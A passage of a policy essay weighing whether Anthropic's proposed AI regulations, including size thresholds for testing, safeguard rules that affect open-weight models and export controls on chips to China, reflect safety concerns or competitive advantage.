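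But fixed costs favour large companies. If tests and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they would take about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its recent annual rate of $68 billion, but 4 percent for a company with $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 addresses this with size thresholds. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases* says the framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

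Limits that high would spare most start-ups. But like any fixed threshold, they could miss a growing number of dangerous models as training got cheaper, and lowering the limits would burden small competitors.

A shared testing standard also affects open and closed developers differently. If a model could help with a cyberattack, a closed developer can add filters and monitor its customers, but an open-weight developer can't rely on filters because users can remove them. If a model is dangerous without safeguards, a rule that requires effective safeguards amounts to a ban on publishing its weights. Amodei can consistently say that he opposes a general ban, but the rule will block more open-weight models as they improve. The reason for the rule may be sound in biology, where he fears that defenses would take years, but the rule would still bring Anthropic more customers.

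The measures aimed at China most clearly help Anthropic against competitors. Amodei wants to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centres and act against distillation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reports that current policy lets approved Chinese buyers get Nvidia's H200 chips with a 25 percent surcharge, but not its newest ones. Amodei argues that a longer American lead would give developers room to be careful. The racing model supports him in that a developer further ahead can do more for safety, but it cannot show whether the companies would use their lead for safety or for profit.

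Whether Anthropic would benefit from a rule can't settle the charge, because a sincere company and a selfish one could support many of the same rules. Its behavior when a rule goes against it would be more informative. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian report on Amodei's essay, so legislation may become more likely. If a regulator then used a proper legal process to block a Claude model while a rival's stayed on sale, Anthropic would have to decide whether it still supported the regulatory power it had asked for.
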